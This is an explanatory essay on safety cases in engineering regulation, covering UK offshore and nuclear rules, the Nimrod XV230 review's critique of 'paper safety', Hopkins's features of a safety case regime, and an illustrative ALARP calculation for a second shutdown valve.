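The best practical evidence comes from QNX, Hobbs's own company, which had prepared safety arguments for its operating system in six different years between 2010 and 2016. For the 2018 certification, it kept the GSN diagrams but asked its engineers to record every doubt they could think of, then tried to eliminate the doubts one by one. This exposed more than twenty problems that the earlier arguments had missed. Some were trivial, but others needed changes that took time, and the company made thirteen formal requests to the certification body to let it fix them on an agreed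 schedule.

One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit code for review. In previous years the company had asked whether people followed the rule, and they said yes. This time it asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when they had not. Some programmers replied that when reviewers sent code back for changes, the new version did not always come with the check results. This had bothered them for some time, but had never seemed serious enough to report.

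This is one company's account of its own work, with no comparison group, and a fresh look by any method might have found problems. The account also doesn't show that the finished product failed less often. Still, the story about the code check is better evidence than the total, because the rule was the same and the main change was the question. The account also suggests a limit to independent review. Outside auditors had accepted all six of the earlier arguments, so unless all the problems were new, the auditors had missed some.

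## The report: what is written down and who reads it

Under Def Stan 00-056, the British military standard, a project has one Safety Case and a series of Safety Case Reports. The Safety Case is the argument, which grows as work proceeds, and the reports record its progress. In its guidance, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for at least five reports before equipment enters service: one with the full business case, and others before the ministry accepts the system, before user trials, before production and before introduction to service. The earliest may contain little more than a list of safety problems and a plan for dealing with them, because no one could honestly write more at that stage.

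The Office for Nuclear Regulation calls all the documentation the safety case and has no separate name for the summary. For a reactor, the documents should identify the hazards and the ways equipment can fail, and explain how the design follows good engineering practice and why the risks are ALARP. They should also state the limits staff must keep to when operating the plant, and the maintenance and inspection the argument depends on.

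The regulator tells its inspectors that the main purpose of this documentation is to give the duty holder the information it needs to run the plant safely. A report therefore has at least two kinds of reader, the inspector and the crew. For the emergency shutdown valve, an inspector would want to know the grounds for believing that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, while the crew would want to know how often to test it and what to do if it takes 40 seconds to seal. Much of the trouble with reports comes from writing the same pages for both readers, or from forgetting about the crew.

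### What British offshore law asks for

Offshore law treats a safety case purely as a document. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define it as one that contains certain listed particulars. For a platform that produces oil or gas, most of them are in Schedule 6 to the regulations, which has 24 numbered paragraphs. Grouped by subject, they come to this:

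| Subject | What the operator must put in |
|---|---|
| People | Who operates the platform; how many people it will carry and can carry; how the workforce took part in preparing the document |
| Management | The company's policy on preventing major accidents, if it has to have one; its safety and environmental management system; its scheme for independent checks on critical equipment; what it did about the regulator's comments on the design |
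| Platform and site | Main design requirements, operating limits and codes used; structure, plant and layout; connected wells and pipelines; weather, sea and seabed |
| Operations | What the platform is able to do and what it will do; any work carried out jointly with other installations |
| Preventing accidents | Equipment and arrangements for controlling wells, containing hazardous substances and preventing fire and explosion; details of any pipeline that could cause a major accident |
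| Surviving accidents | Protection from fire, smoke, explosion and toxic gas; the temporary refuge and the routes to it; means of evacuation; emergency plans; how control systems will keep working if everyone has left |
| Environment | Information on major accidents that could damage the environment; an assessment made under the oil pollution regulations |
| Anything else | "Any other relevant details" |

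Nearly every entry in the schedule requires a description, a copy or "particulars", and the word "demonstrate" does not appear. An operator could complete the list truthfully without giving any reason to believe the platform is safe. For example, it could describe a temporary refuge with walls that resist fire for two hours but not say how long a fire might last.

Regulation 16 closes much of this gap. It requires enough particulars about a production platform "to demonstrate" that the management system is adequate, that there are adequate arrangements for auditing it, that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it has assessed the risks and taken suitable measures to control them. To demonstrate that it has identified every such hazard, an operator has to not only list them but explain how it searched and why the search would have found any others.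 Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to state and defend this same claim of completeness.

So a report with no argument in it would satisfy the schedule but not the law. The law is still less strict than Kelly or Ladkin. It requires several separate demonstrations, but the operator never has to join them into one line of reasoning about the platform as a whole. It also requires them as "particulars", so a company in a hurry may supply more facts and leave the reasoning to the reader.

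### Description in place of argument

Many companies seem to have done exactly that. In *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003) build on expert advice to the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. They describe a typical report from a hazardous industry as an account of the technical and management systems and a risk assessment. The risk assessment contains most of whatever argument there is. It is often only weakly connected to the safety measures described elsewhere, and the reader has to follow cross-references between sections to find out which measures control which risks.

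Some oil refineries use hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic, in a process called alkylation. A typical risk assessment for such a refinery starts after the company has chosen the process. It does not explain why the company chose that process or what alternatives it rejected, although this choice may be the company's most important safety decision.

Similarly, a company adapts its safety management system from an international standard or a respected template, describes it at length in its report, and leaves the reader to infer that the system must be good because of where it came from. Conlin and colleagues would rather the company explain why the system suits this particular site and answer the obvious objection that another might suit it better. They point out that safety researchers disagree about how organisations should manage danger, and that one could read "many, many safety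 cases" without learning about this disagreement.

Their remedy is to organise the report around Toulmin's model. The report would open with the claim and its grounds, then give the warrants, backing and rebuttals. It would include a plan for strengthening the argument as well as one for reducing the risks. It would also record who developed the argument and over what period, because readers should have less confidence in an argument written in a rush or at a distance from the operation.

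Conlin and colleagues rely on professional experience, don't count how many reports had these faults, and wrote before the current offshore regulations. But Kelly made much the same complaint in the same year, about pages of failure analysis that never reach a conclusion, and the wording of the law helps explain why such reports get written.

### Who writes, checks and revises it

On a production platform, the operator is responsible for the report. An independent "verifier" examines the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one, which would include the shutdown valve. The operator must consider the verifier's reports and reservations, then submit a statement that its list of critical equipment and the maintenance arrangements are suitable. The verifier mainly checks that the equipment is suitable and in good repair, which doesn't establish that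 the argument for the whole platform is sound. The verifier could be satisfied with every valve even if the platform's designers had overlooked a hazard.

The operator must thoroughly review the report at least every five years after its first acceptance. It must also revise the report whenever appropriate, and a revision that makes a material change has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Moving a production platform to a new location counts as a material change, but drilling or working on a well does not, because it has its own notification procedure. The operator must keep a copy of the current report on the platform and make sure that people follow the procedures in it that affect safety.

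Military projects have more discretion. A project's safety management plan names the person who oversees the documents and sets out how the ministry will approve them. Under the ministry's guidance, suitably qualified people should write them and someone at an appropriate level should approve them. "Where necessary", independent experts review them and the project submits them to outside regulators. If a project has to go ahead without some safety information, the report carries caveats. Under the guidance, managers should consider how they will inform the equipment's users and enforce the restrictions, and whether several restrictions might combine to create a new danger.

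These are sensible questions, but they depend on managers knowing what is missing, and the managers who signed the Nimrod safety case did not know.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 the RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. No enemy had fired on it. The crew could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

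Most of the wreckage soon disappeared, but a military board of inquiry used photographs and recording equipment from the crash site to work out the probable cause. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led a wider review, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, confirms that fuel met a very hot air duct in a bay next to one of the tanks. The fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, and the next most likely source was a leak from a coupling.

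The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added another system supplied with hot air in about 1979, and in about 1989 it installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, an event that Haddon-Cave thought "should have been a 'wake up call'".

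From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, to identify and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

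BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and according to the executive summary it deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding hazards, and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

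In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to a nuclear industry conference, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the handover and signing took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. The work had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, had helped with it, and very few people there knew it existed.

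Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Such judgements are easier to make in hindsight, but this one is unusually well supported. The mechanics in the fault tree experiment overlooked causes that were missing from the diagram, whereas BAE Systems had already listed and numbered the danger of the hot duct but had not finished assessing it.

The review strongly criticised ten individuals, but it also blamed the conditions in which some of them worked. Its chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes years of reorganisation at the ministry, whose logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. The RAF lost its chief engineer's post and its flight safety inspectorate. In 1998 a review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people. The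 team's concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that year as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The head of the project team told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed the tier of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted this as part of the explanation for the poor safety case, but not as an excuse.

The review had no statutory powers and worked in ministry buildings with some ministry staff. Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that its conclusions and its willingness to name people still leave little doubt about its independence.

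### From "safety case" to "risk case"

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep the concept of a safety case but stop leaving the work to industry. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document, supported by a single register of risks, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role in writing it. He proposed calling it a "Risk Case", because its purpose was to manage risk and the old name implied safety. He wanted it to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", or SHAPED for short.

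Under this proposal, the regulator and the armed services would draw up the Risk Cases together, and the regulator would own them. Cullen had given that work to the operator so that the regulator could stand back and challenge it. A regulator that owns the document has a stake in defending it, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that Haddon-Cave made one of his four main principles.

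In December 2009 the defence secretary told MPs how the government would carry out the recommendations, concentrating on creating a Military Aviation Authority (MAA), managing airworthiness, and the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The authority exists, but the new name for safety cases did not catch on. The MAA's manual, *MASSC*, covers "Air System Safety Cases" and warns about pitfalls drawn from the Nimrod.

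In the mailing-list discussion where Ladkin collected his definitions, the engineer Matthew Squair asked why people had not adopted "risk case". He thought the old term survived because safety cases are a form of advocacy, like business cases. He would have more faith in them if every one had to undergo "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if the authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. That would be a much bigger change than a new title, which would not have stopped BAE Systems from leaving 40% of its hazards open.

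### What failed on the Nimrod

The argument was bad because its writers already believed the conclusion. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is evidence about similar aircraft under similar conditions. The Nimrod entered service in 1969, so roughly the first 20 years of its record came before one of the most important modifications, the permanent refuelling equipment of about 1989. The aircraft had also aged, and the RAF began using them more heavily in the late 1990s. The duct rupture on XV227, which happened during work on the safety case, was a defeater in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense.

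The ministry's guidance still contains a version of the same assumption. Where equipment is already in service without a safety case, the ministry expects earlier work to have identified "the majority, and most likely all" of the hazards. It still asks for a fresh review that uses accident and defect records and even anecdotal evidence, but people who expect to find nothing new are unlikely to do it well.

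The report failed as a means of communication, because the people who approved it did not learn how many hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave criticised both the project team and QinetiQ for not reading BAE Systems' reports, and the slides at the handover meeting took the place of the documents. Careful readers would presumably have noticed the open hazards, so concealment by BAE Systems is not a full explanation.

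There was probably no safety case regime in the sense of a law under which an aircraft could fly only after a regulator accepted its safety case. The executive summary describes work by a contractor, its customer and the customer's adviser, and mentions no outside regulator. Haddon-Cave wrote of a "Safety Case regime" that had lost its way, but he meant the ministry's own system. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, prefers the phrase "what was called a safety case regime". Haddon-Cave's recommendation for an independent airworthiness authority suggests that he also saw that an outside regulator was missing.

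An outside regulator would not necessarily have caught H73. Railways had a national inspectorate and had been subject to safety case regulations since 1994, yet witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry described similar faults. Haddon-Cave recounts that one former railway inspector told the inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. They seldom assessed whether the safety case itself was adequate.

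### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave called the general problem "paper safety", meaning documentation that satisfies a requirement without making the system safer. He listed twelve faults in military safety cases, including faults of reasoning and oversight as well as faults in the document itself. Writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and assessed old aircraft as though they were still as designed. Auditors checked the process but not the substance.

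Haddon-Cave complained that the documents were long, repetitive and hard to understand, partly because bulk helped consultants to justify their invoices and gave a report what he called a "thud factor". Some consultants had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. Some of the work was so mechanical that secretaries at the consultants' offices had prepared the documents. For old aircraft, the writers searched through decades of design paperwork. Haddon-Cave agreed with Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, that it was counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written when the aircraft was new. They wanted writers to look for hazards with inadequate controls, and to argue that "the risks are controlled", which leaves room to say where they are not.

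Many finished reports went on a shelf. Kelly had described this in 2008 in "Are Safety Cases Working?", which Haddon-Cave summarises. Kelly thought a safety case had failed if it was so hard to approach that people were "happy never to refer to it again". This was one of seven traps. He considered the biggest to be making it the goal to produce a document, so that a company spends a lot of money and gets no safety benefit. He also warned about the "apologetic" safety case, in which developers explain away a flaw because a redesign would cost too much, and about diagrams so colourful and complicated that they create confidence by themselves.

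A safety case report can be too long for even a careful reader to follow. *Safety Case Development*, which draws on experience in aerospace, cars, nuclear power and rail, says the usual product is one long document that links the results in many others. As standards demand more detail and systems become more complex, the volume of evidence makes the main argument hard to see. Thompson and Taylor's offshore reports of up to 1,000 pages are a natural result of these demands.

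The Office for Nuclear Regulation now gives its inspectors an appendix on the Nimrod review's findings and Kelly's traps. To make documents usable, the Office advises that the people directly responsible for safety should clearly own them and be able to understand them. Inspectors should also check that the licensee has identified everything the argument requires people to do, such as keeping within an operating limit or carrying out an inspection, and can trace each requirement to the plant.

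People disagree about whether a report should be a "living document". Haddon-Cave thinks it should, and lists neglect after completion among his twelve faults. Conlin and colleagues doubt that a document which has to satisfy a regulator can change quickly enough for daily use. In their view, staff work from procedures, and somebody periodically updates the report to match. They would worry about a company that claimed to manage safety directly from its report. Under the nuclear approach, both sides can be mostly right. A technician doesn't need to consult the report every morning if its requirements are in the maintenance schedule, but somebody has to check the report when the schedule changes.

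### Should the workforce write it?

Haddon-Cave wanted reports to be "home-grown". A senior railway inspector took a similar view at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, which Cullen also led, saying that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". The consultancy Entec, which advised Cullen, thought that employees who helped to produce a safety case would feel they owned it and be more committed to its arguments.

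Conlin and colleagues are much more sceptical of the idea, although their paper develops the same advice. They call it naive to expect that writing a safety case will motivate the workforce to improve safety, because there are better ways to involve people and a company is unlikely to repeat the initial effort every few years. They also doubt that the staff know enough. They write that a visitor to a plant in an earthquake zone would trust a seismologist's analysis over the workers' experience.

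The seismologist is a good example for earthquakes but a poor one for maintenance, because outside experts are unlikely to know that crews free a sticking valve and record only the second test. At QNX, the programmers knew about the missing check results long before the auditors did. It seems reasonable for specialists to analyse what only they understand and for the people who run the system to check whether the analysis describes the system as they run it, a check the Nimrod safety case lacked.

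### A record that other people can use

Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave told the nuclear conference in 2017 that safety cases were "invaluable" when used properly. He thought they gave structure to anticipating and reducing risk. He compared a good safety case to the Pompidou Centre in Paris, which has its pipes and ducts on the outside, because a reader should be able to see how the case works.

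A more modest defence of the report is that it records safety decisions that people on large projects may otherwise forget, which is useful even if the report contains little argument. The ministry's guidance lists high staff turnover and poor corporate memory among its reasons for keeping a structured written record of these decisions. It also says that courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony, which is a good reason to write things down but also gives companies a motive to write for the lawyers.

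Les Chambers, another engineer in the mailing-list discussion, described a project where the record was useful. He wrote the safety case for an environmental control system in an underground railway in Asia. The project employed 50 people and lasted three years. Detailed European rail standards governed the team's work and required a safety case. His had a simple structure, setting out what the team had planned to do about safety, what it had done, and the evidence that it had done it.

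Most of the detail was in a hazard log, where the team recorded each hazard as they found it, the corrective action, and evidence that the action had been taken. At the end, Chambers verified that the team had closed every hazard in the log. He wrote that it was easy to lose track of the safety work with people coming and going for three years, and that the report was a neat way to make sure nothing had been missed. It was also a clear way to communicate with the rail authority, which was "pleased and astounded" that the team had gone to such lengths.

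Squair distinguishes a statement of what engineers found and did from a claim that the system is safe for a stated reason. Chambers mostly wrote the former, so this is hardly a safety case by Squair's test. Leveson replied that everyone writes a final report, and that this was not what she was criticising. But the Nimrod needed Chambers's last step. Anyone who went through BAE Systems' hazards one by one, looking for evidence that each was closed, would have had to stop at H73.

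The example is limited because it is Chambers's own account, he checked the log himself, and checking a log doesn't reveal a hazard that nobody entered. He also wrote that beautiful records of a review or test often have no bearing on whether it was any good, and that a regulator is unlikely to find a problem buried in the details. He thought a regulator could instead look for gross departures from good practice. In his view, a company that produces no paperwork probably lacks a safety culture, one whose paperwork looks bad lacks the right people, and the regulator should intervene in either case.

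## The regime: permission to operate that depends on acceptance

Chambers wants regulators to treat a company's paperwork as a clue to how well it manages safety. Britain's offshore regulator can go much further, because a new platform cannot legally produce oil or gas until the regulator has accepted the platform's safety case. The operator pays for any delay.

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* set out the law for the open sea around Great Britain. Regulations from 2005 still apply in estuaries and other internal waters. The current version of the 2015 regulations dates from April 2026 and also covers offshore carbon dioxide storage and hydrogen production.

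### From the first design to submission

The duty holder is the operator of a production platform, or the owner of a drilling rig or a floating hotel for workers. The oil field's licence holder must make sure that any operator it appoints can carry out the operator's legal duties. All these companies deal with the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator. HSE acts alone on carbon storage and hydrogen.

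An operator first approaches the regulator while engineers are still designing the platform. It sends a "design notification" early enough to take account of any comments that arrive within three months, and the regulator must either comment or state that it has no comments. The regulator does not approve the design. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a guide for inspectors, explains that an operator may consider a comment and do nothing about it, but may later find that its safety case is not acceptable. This is a serious threat, because it costs far less to move an accommodation block on a drawing than at sea. (HSE wrote the guide for the older regulations, but describes the principles as broadly the same under the current ones.)

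The operator must submit the report at least six months before operation starts, and a rig's owner must do so at least three months before moving the rig into position, unless the regulator allows less time. Operation starts when the operator begins drilling a well that could release oil or gas, or first brings oil or gas aboard through a well or pipeline. Workers may therefore live on a platform for some time before it needs an accepted safety case, although general safety law already protects them. According to HSE's guide, a company commits an offence by operating without acceptance, but not by submitting a late or incomplete report.

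Wells have a lighter procedure than platforms, even though blowouts come from wells. The well's operator must notify the regulator 21 days before drilling, or ten days before some smaller jobs, and may go ahead unless the regulator objects. An independent examiner reviews the well first, which gives some protection. For a platform, the regulator has six months, and operation cannot start until it accepts the safety case.

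### 180 days of assessment

The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out the assessment day by day. For a production platform it runs roughly like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A coordinator assigns the report to the people who will handle it |
| 2–15 | A manager reviews it, sends it back if it has little prospect of acceptance, and otherwise writes instructions for the specialists |
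| 16–85 | Specialists read their parts and raise "assessment issues" with the operator |
| Up to 104 | The operator answers the issues |
| 85–120 | The manager checks progress and considers whether the decision will need more time |
| Up to 170 | Specialists assess the answers and complete their findings |
| 171–175 | The manager recommends acceptance or refusal |
| 176–180 | A separate decision maker decides |

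A drilling rig, a major change to an existing platform or a plan to dismantle one goes through the same steps in 90 days.

The specialists in subjects such as structures, pipelines, wells and human factors each complete a standard form. HSE publishes the forms and encourages operators to fill them in themselves, because this speeds up the work and improves the reports. Operators can now look up what the regulator wants, which Wendes's colleagues at BP had to guess. This saves everyone time, but it also makes it easier to write to satisfy the form.

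Specialists must keep to their instructions and do not have to reassess information that the regulator has already accepted. This is sensible on a platform that changes often, but an assumption that nobody questioned in the original report is unlikely to be questioned later. Dividing the work by subject can also hide inconsistencies. If the valve's testers and the fire modellers mean different things by "closed", the specialists who review their work may each find their own part satisfactory. The manager who combines the findings is mainly responsible for noticing that the two parts do not fit together.

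The regulator has separate procedures for disagreements between specialists and for "finely balanced" decisions, so it evidently expects that some reports will not be clearly acceptable or unacceptable.

### What acceptance means

According to HSE's guide, acceptance is a professional judgement that the document contains a reasoned case for health and safety, and it "does not mean that the installation is safe". HSE's legal adviser considered three tests reasonable. The report must contain all the facts the regulations require. It must show no obvious, non-trivial breach of safety law unless it includes a plan to put the breach right. Its demonstrations must not be deficient.

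A demonstration is deficient if, for example, the company searched for hazards so poorly that its decisions about risk have no sound basis, or if it is reasonably practicable for the company to reduce the risk further. This test is demanding as written, but the guide interprets "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove", and tells inspectors to rely on professional judgement rather than extensive scrutiny.

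The regulator also does not check the platform against the report before accepting it. An assessor reading about the shutdown valve might well ask whether 2,995 tests in calm weather are good evidence of how it would work in a fire, but could not know that the crew had freed a sticking valve and logged only the second test. Because the regulator can accept false claims in this way, the guide treats an intentionally misleading report as a serious breach.

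### Refusal and suspension

If the regulator refuses, the platform cannot operate. The company can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the refusal stands in the meantime.

The regulator also has powers over platforms that are already running. It can direct the duty holder to revise the report, explaining why each revision is necessary and allowing at least 28 days. If it does not accept the revised report, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must stop operating until the regulator lifts the suspension. It can also prohibit operation if it considers the measures in the report insufficient to meet the law. A person who breaches the regulations can go to prison for up to two years.

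These powers matter even if the regulator seldom uses them. An operator has good reason to answer an assessor's question properly if it expects a poor answer to stop production for months. BAE Systems and the Nimrod project team never had that reason.

### Checking the platform against its report

Acceptance relies on what the company has written, so inspectors have to check later whether it is true. A duty holder that does not follow the safety procedures in its current report commits an offence, unless following them would have been more dangerous and there was no time to revise the report. In its guide, HSE tells inspectors to concentrate on significant breaches and not to prosecute oversights or small details.

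Each year the regulator plans its offshore visits to every duty holder. Inspectors check a sample of the precautions described in the report to see whether they work in practice. This is a better use of a visit than checking that the paperwork is up to date, which is the habit the former railway inspector described to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry.

Five-yearly reviews give the duty holder another chance to find errors. The duty holder does the review itself and sends the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing. An accepted change between reviews does not restart the five years, because the regulator will have assessed only the parts that changed. HSE advises companies to include people in the review who neither run the platform nor maintain its safety case, and to consult the workforce's safety representatives. HSE is most likely to order an early review if it suspects that the report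 no longer matches the platform.

If an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the duty holder must reduce the risk, stopping work if necessary, without waiting for a revised safety case. It must tell the regulator within 24 hours of acting.

### Hopkins's five features

A government could copy all these rules and still not get the benefit. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, warns that many countries have made the mistake of thinking that legislation is enough. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, describes five features of a mature regime, drawing mainly on British and Australian offshore practice:

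- Companies manage hazards systematically.
- They make their case to a regulator, which accepts or rejects it.
- The regulator is competent, independent and well funded.
- The workforce takes part.
- The operator has a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

He argues that the features depend on each other and that a working regime needs them all. When he wrote, for example, American refineries and chemical plants had to analyse their hazards and choose controls. But no regulator judged their plans before start-up, so a company that chose a weak control did not have to defend the choice to anyone.

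Requiring a company to defend its choice is of little use if the regulator cannot follow the defence. Hopkins thinks that acceptance without expertise becomes a rubber stamp, and uses the Nimrod to show what happens when no outside regulator challenges a safety case. He also expects inspectors to do demanding work on site, using "bowtie" diagrams, which put an accident in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls in between. An inspector can pick a control, such as the shutdown valve, and check whether it works. People who can do this, and can talk to a company's risk managers as equals, command much higher salaries than regulators traditionally pay.

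The general duty applies where no rule clearly does. After the disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, the American workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in further fines for failing to reduce risks. Part of the dispute concerned old relief valves that did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. Hopkins argues that under a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, a company gains nothing by proving that a rule does not technically apply.

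*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the general point with the example of a cliff. If the law requires a one-metre rail at the edge, and somebody falls over after the owner has installed one, the fault lies with the people who wrote the rule. If the law instead requires the owner to prevent people from falling, the owner remains responsible for considering falls that a rail would not prevent.

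The wording of the duty also matters. American law also had a general duty, but it covered only recognised hazards that were causing or likely to cause death or serious harm. A refinery has many layers of protection, so omitting one automatic cut-out seldom makes an accident likely. A regulator relying on that duty would have trouble insisting on the cut-out. Under ALARP, the regulator only has to argue that fitting one is reasonably practicable.

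Hopkins says least about why a regime needs workforce involvement. He reports that people widely recognise its importance and that unions often complain about how companies carry it out, but he gives no example of a regime that failed without it. The best reason is probably that workers know things that assessors and visiting inspectors are unlikely to discover, such as the unrecorded valve test.

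His claim that all five features are necessary is also partly a matter of definition. He writes that the United States cannot claim to have a safety case regime until it adopts the features it lacks. That determines what to call the American system, but it doesn't show how much safety each feature would add by itself.

### Is a second valve worth £500,000?

The regulator's power comes from the general duty, and an example with invented figures shows how strong that power is. Suppose the platform needs its shutdown valve about once in ten years, and the valve fails on 1 demand in 1,000. On average it will fail when needed once in 10,000 years. Suppose also that each such failure would kill 20 people, and that a second valve in the same pipeline would cost £500,000.

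If the two valves failed independently, both would fail on only 1 demand in a million. But the same fire could jam both, and the same technician could set both up wrongly. The operator's engineers therefore estimate that the second valve would reduce the accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the platform's remaining 25 years, the expected number of deaths falls by

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 20 × 25 = 0.045.

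At £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £90,000. The valve fails an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs more than five times that. Under ALARP, however, the operator may leave it out only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator must therefore fit the valve if "grossly" means more than ten times the benefit (£900,000), but not if it means more than three times (£270,000).

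So the decision depends on a multiplier that the legislation does not specify. It also depends on the estimates, as small changes show:

| What changes | Benefit | Limit at three times | Limit at ten times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | £90,000 | £270,000 | £900,000 |
| The platform needs the valve twice as often | £180,000 | £540,000 | £1,800,000 |
| The second valve only halves the risk, because fires often jam both | £50,000 | £150,000 | £500,000 |
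| The second valve never fails | £100,000 | £300,000 | £1,000,000 |

If the platform needs the valve every five years instead of every ten, the operator must fit a second one even at the lower multiplier. If the second valve only halves the risk, its cost is exactly at the limit for the higher multiplier. An operator that wants to save the money could choose more convenient figures for several of these inputs, and few of those choices would be dishonest.

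In the last row of the table, even a perfect second valve is worth only £100,000, so on these assumptions no level of reliability can justify spending £2 million on one. Anyone arguing for the valve would have to show that the accident is more frequent or more deadly than the engineers think.

### From sums to good practice

Hopkins reports that the British regulator championed this kind of calculation when it introduced offshore safety cases, but later retreated from it and relied more on good industry practice. For the valve, the regulator would ask how many valves comparable platforms have. If most have two, an operator with one will struggle to show that a second is not reasonably practicable, whatever the result of its calculation.

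He attributes the retreat to problems of method and adds a moral objection. Economists' estimates of the value of a life around 2000 were at least 17 times as high for Japan as for Taiwan, and Hopkins supposes that a figure for Nigeria would be even lower. A pipeline company that used such figures could justify spending far less to protect people in Nigeria than in Japan. This is a good objection to using different values for different countries, but a company could avoid it by using one value everywhere. The problem with the valve calculation would remain, because it comes mostly from not knowing how often the accident will happen.

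Good practice also has a weakness, because if it means what most companies do, a whole industry can keep a poor standard. BP's second argument at Texas City, for example, was that most refineries had not upgraded their old valves either. British law gives some protection against this. Hopkins cites a 1982 case for the principle that following industry practice does not automatically satisfy the duty, because a safer method may still have been reasonably practicable. But to use that principle, the regulator has to know about the safer method and be willing to argue for it. A new kind of platform may have no established practice to compare it with, in which case the operator and regulator will again need something like the calculation.

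### Six systems that use similar documents

Elsewhere the law often requires a similar document but attaches different consequences to it.

| System | Main document | What the operator needs before starting |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore Britain | Safety case | The regulator's acceptance |
| Large British chemical sites | Safety report | The regulator's conclusions, and no prohibition |
| British nuclear sites | A safety case for each stage | A licence, then permission for particular stages |
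| High-rise homes in England | Safety case report | Registration, and for a new building a completion certificate; the regulator assesses the report later |
| Offshore Australia | Safety case | The regulator's acceptance |
| British railways since 2006 | Application describing the safety management system | A safety certificate or authorisation |

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) set the rules for onshore chemical sites. Operators of "upper-tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, must write a safety report demonstrating that they have identified the possible major accidents and taken the measures necessary to prevent them. The old CIMAH reports had to do less. Operators cannot start building a new site, or later start operating it, until they have received the regulator's conclusions on the report.

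An offshore platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. The operator of an onshore chemical plant only has to wait for the regulator's conclusions, and can then start unless the regulator prohibits it. If the regulator concluded that a report failed to demonstrate adequate protection against fire, it would refuse the safety case offshore and the platform would stay shut. Onshore, it would have to issue a prohibition to keep the plant shut. The COMAH regulations oblige it to do so if the operator's measures are "seriously deficient", so a poor report will not necessarily stop a tolerable plant from starting.

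COMAH therefore lacks some of what Hopkins lists as part of a safety case regime, although he calls its 1999 predecessor one. It still imposes the general duty, requiring "all measures necessary", which HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* interprets as ALARP for risks to people and the best available technology for risks to the environment. The reports also have readers that offshore safety cases do not. Planners use them to decide what can safely go next to a site, and local authorities need the operator's information to write emergency plans for people living nearby.

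**Nuclear sites.** A reactor takes many years to build, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a series of safety cases, the first of which is mostly a statement of intentions. Separate licence conditions cover construction, commissioning, modification and decommissioning. The licensee and the regulator agree on which documents the licensee will submit for each permission, and the regulator can keep the project from moving to the next stage until it is satisfied.

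This lets the regulator object to a design before it is built, whereas its offshore counterpart can only comment on one. The regulator can also assess a reactor design before anyone has a licence to build it. However, it does not accept *the* safety case at a single moment, so an outsider may find it hard to tell which document supports which decision.

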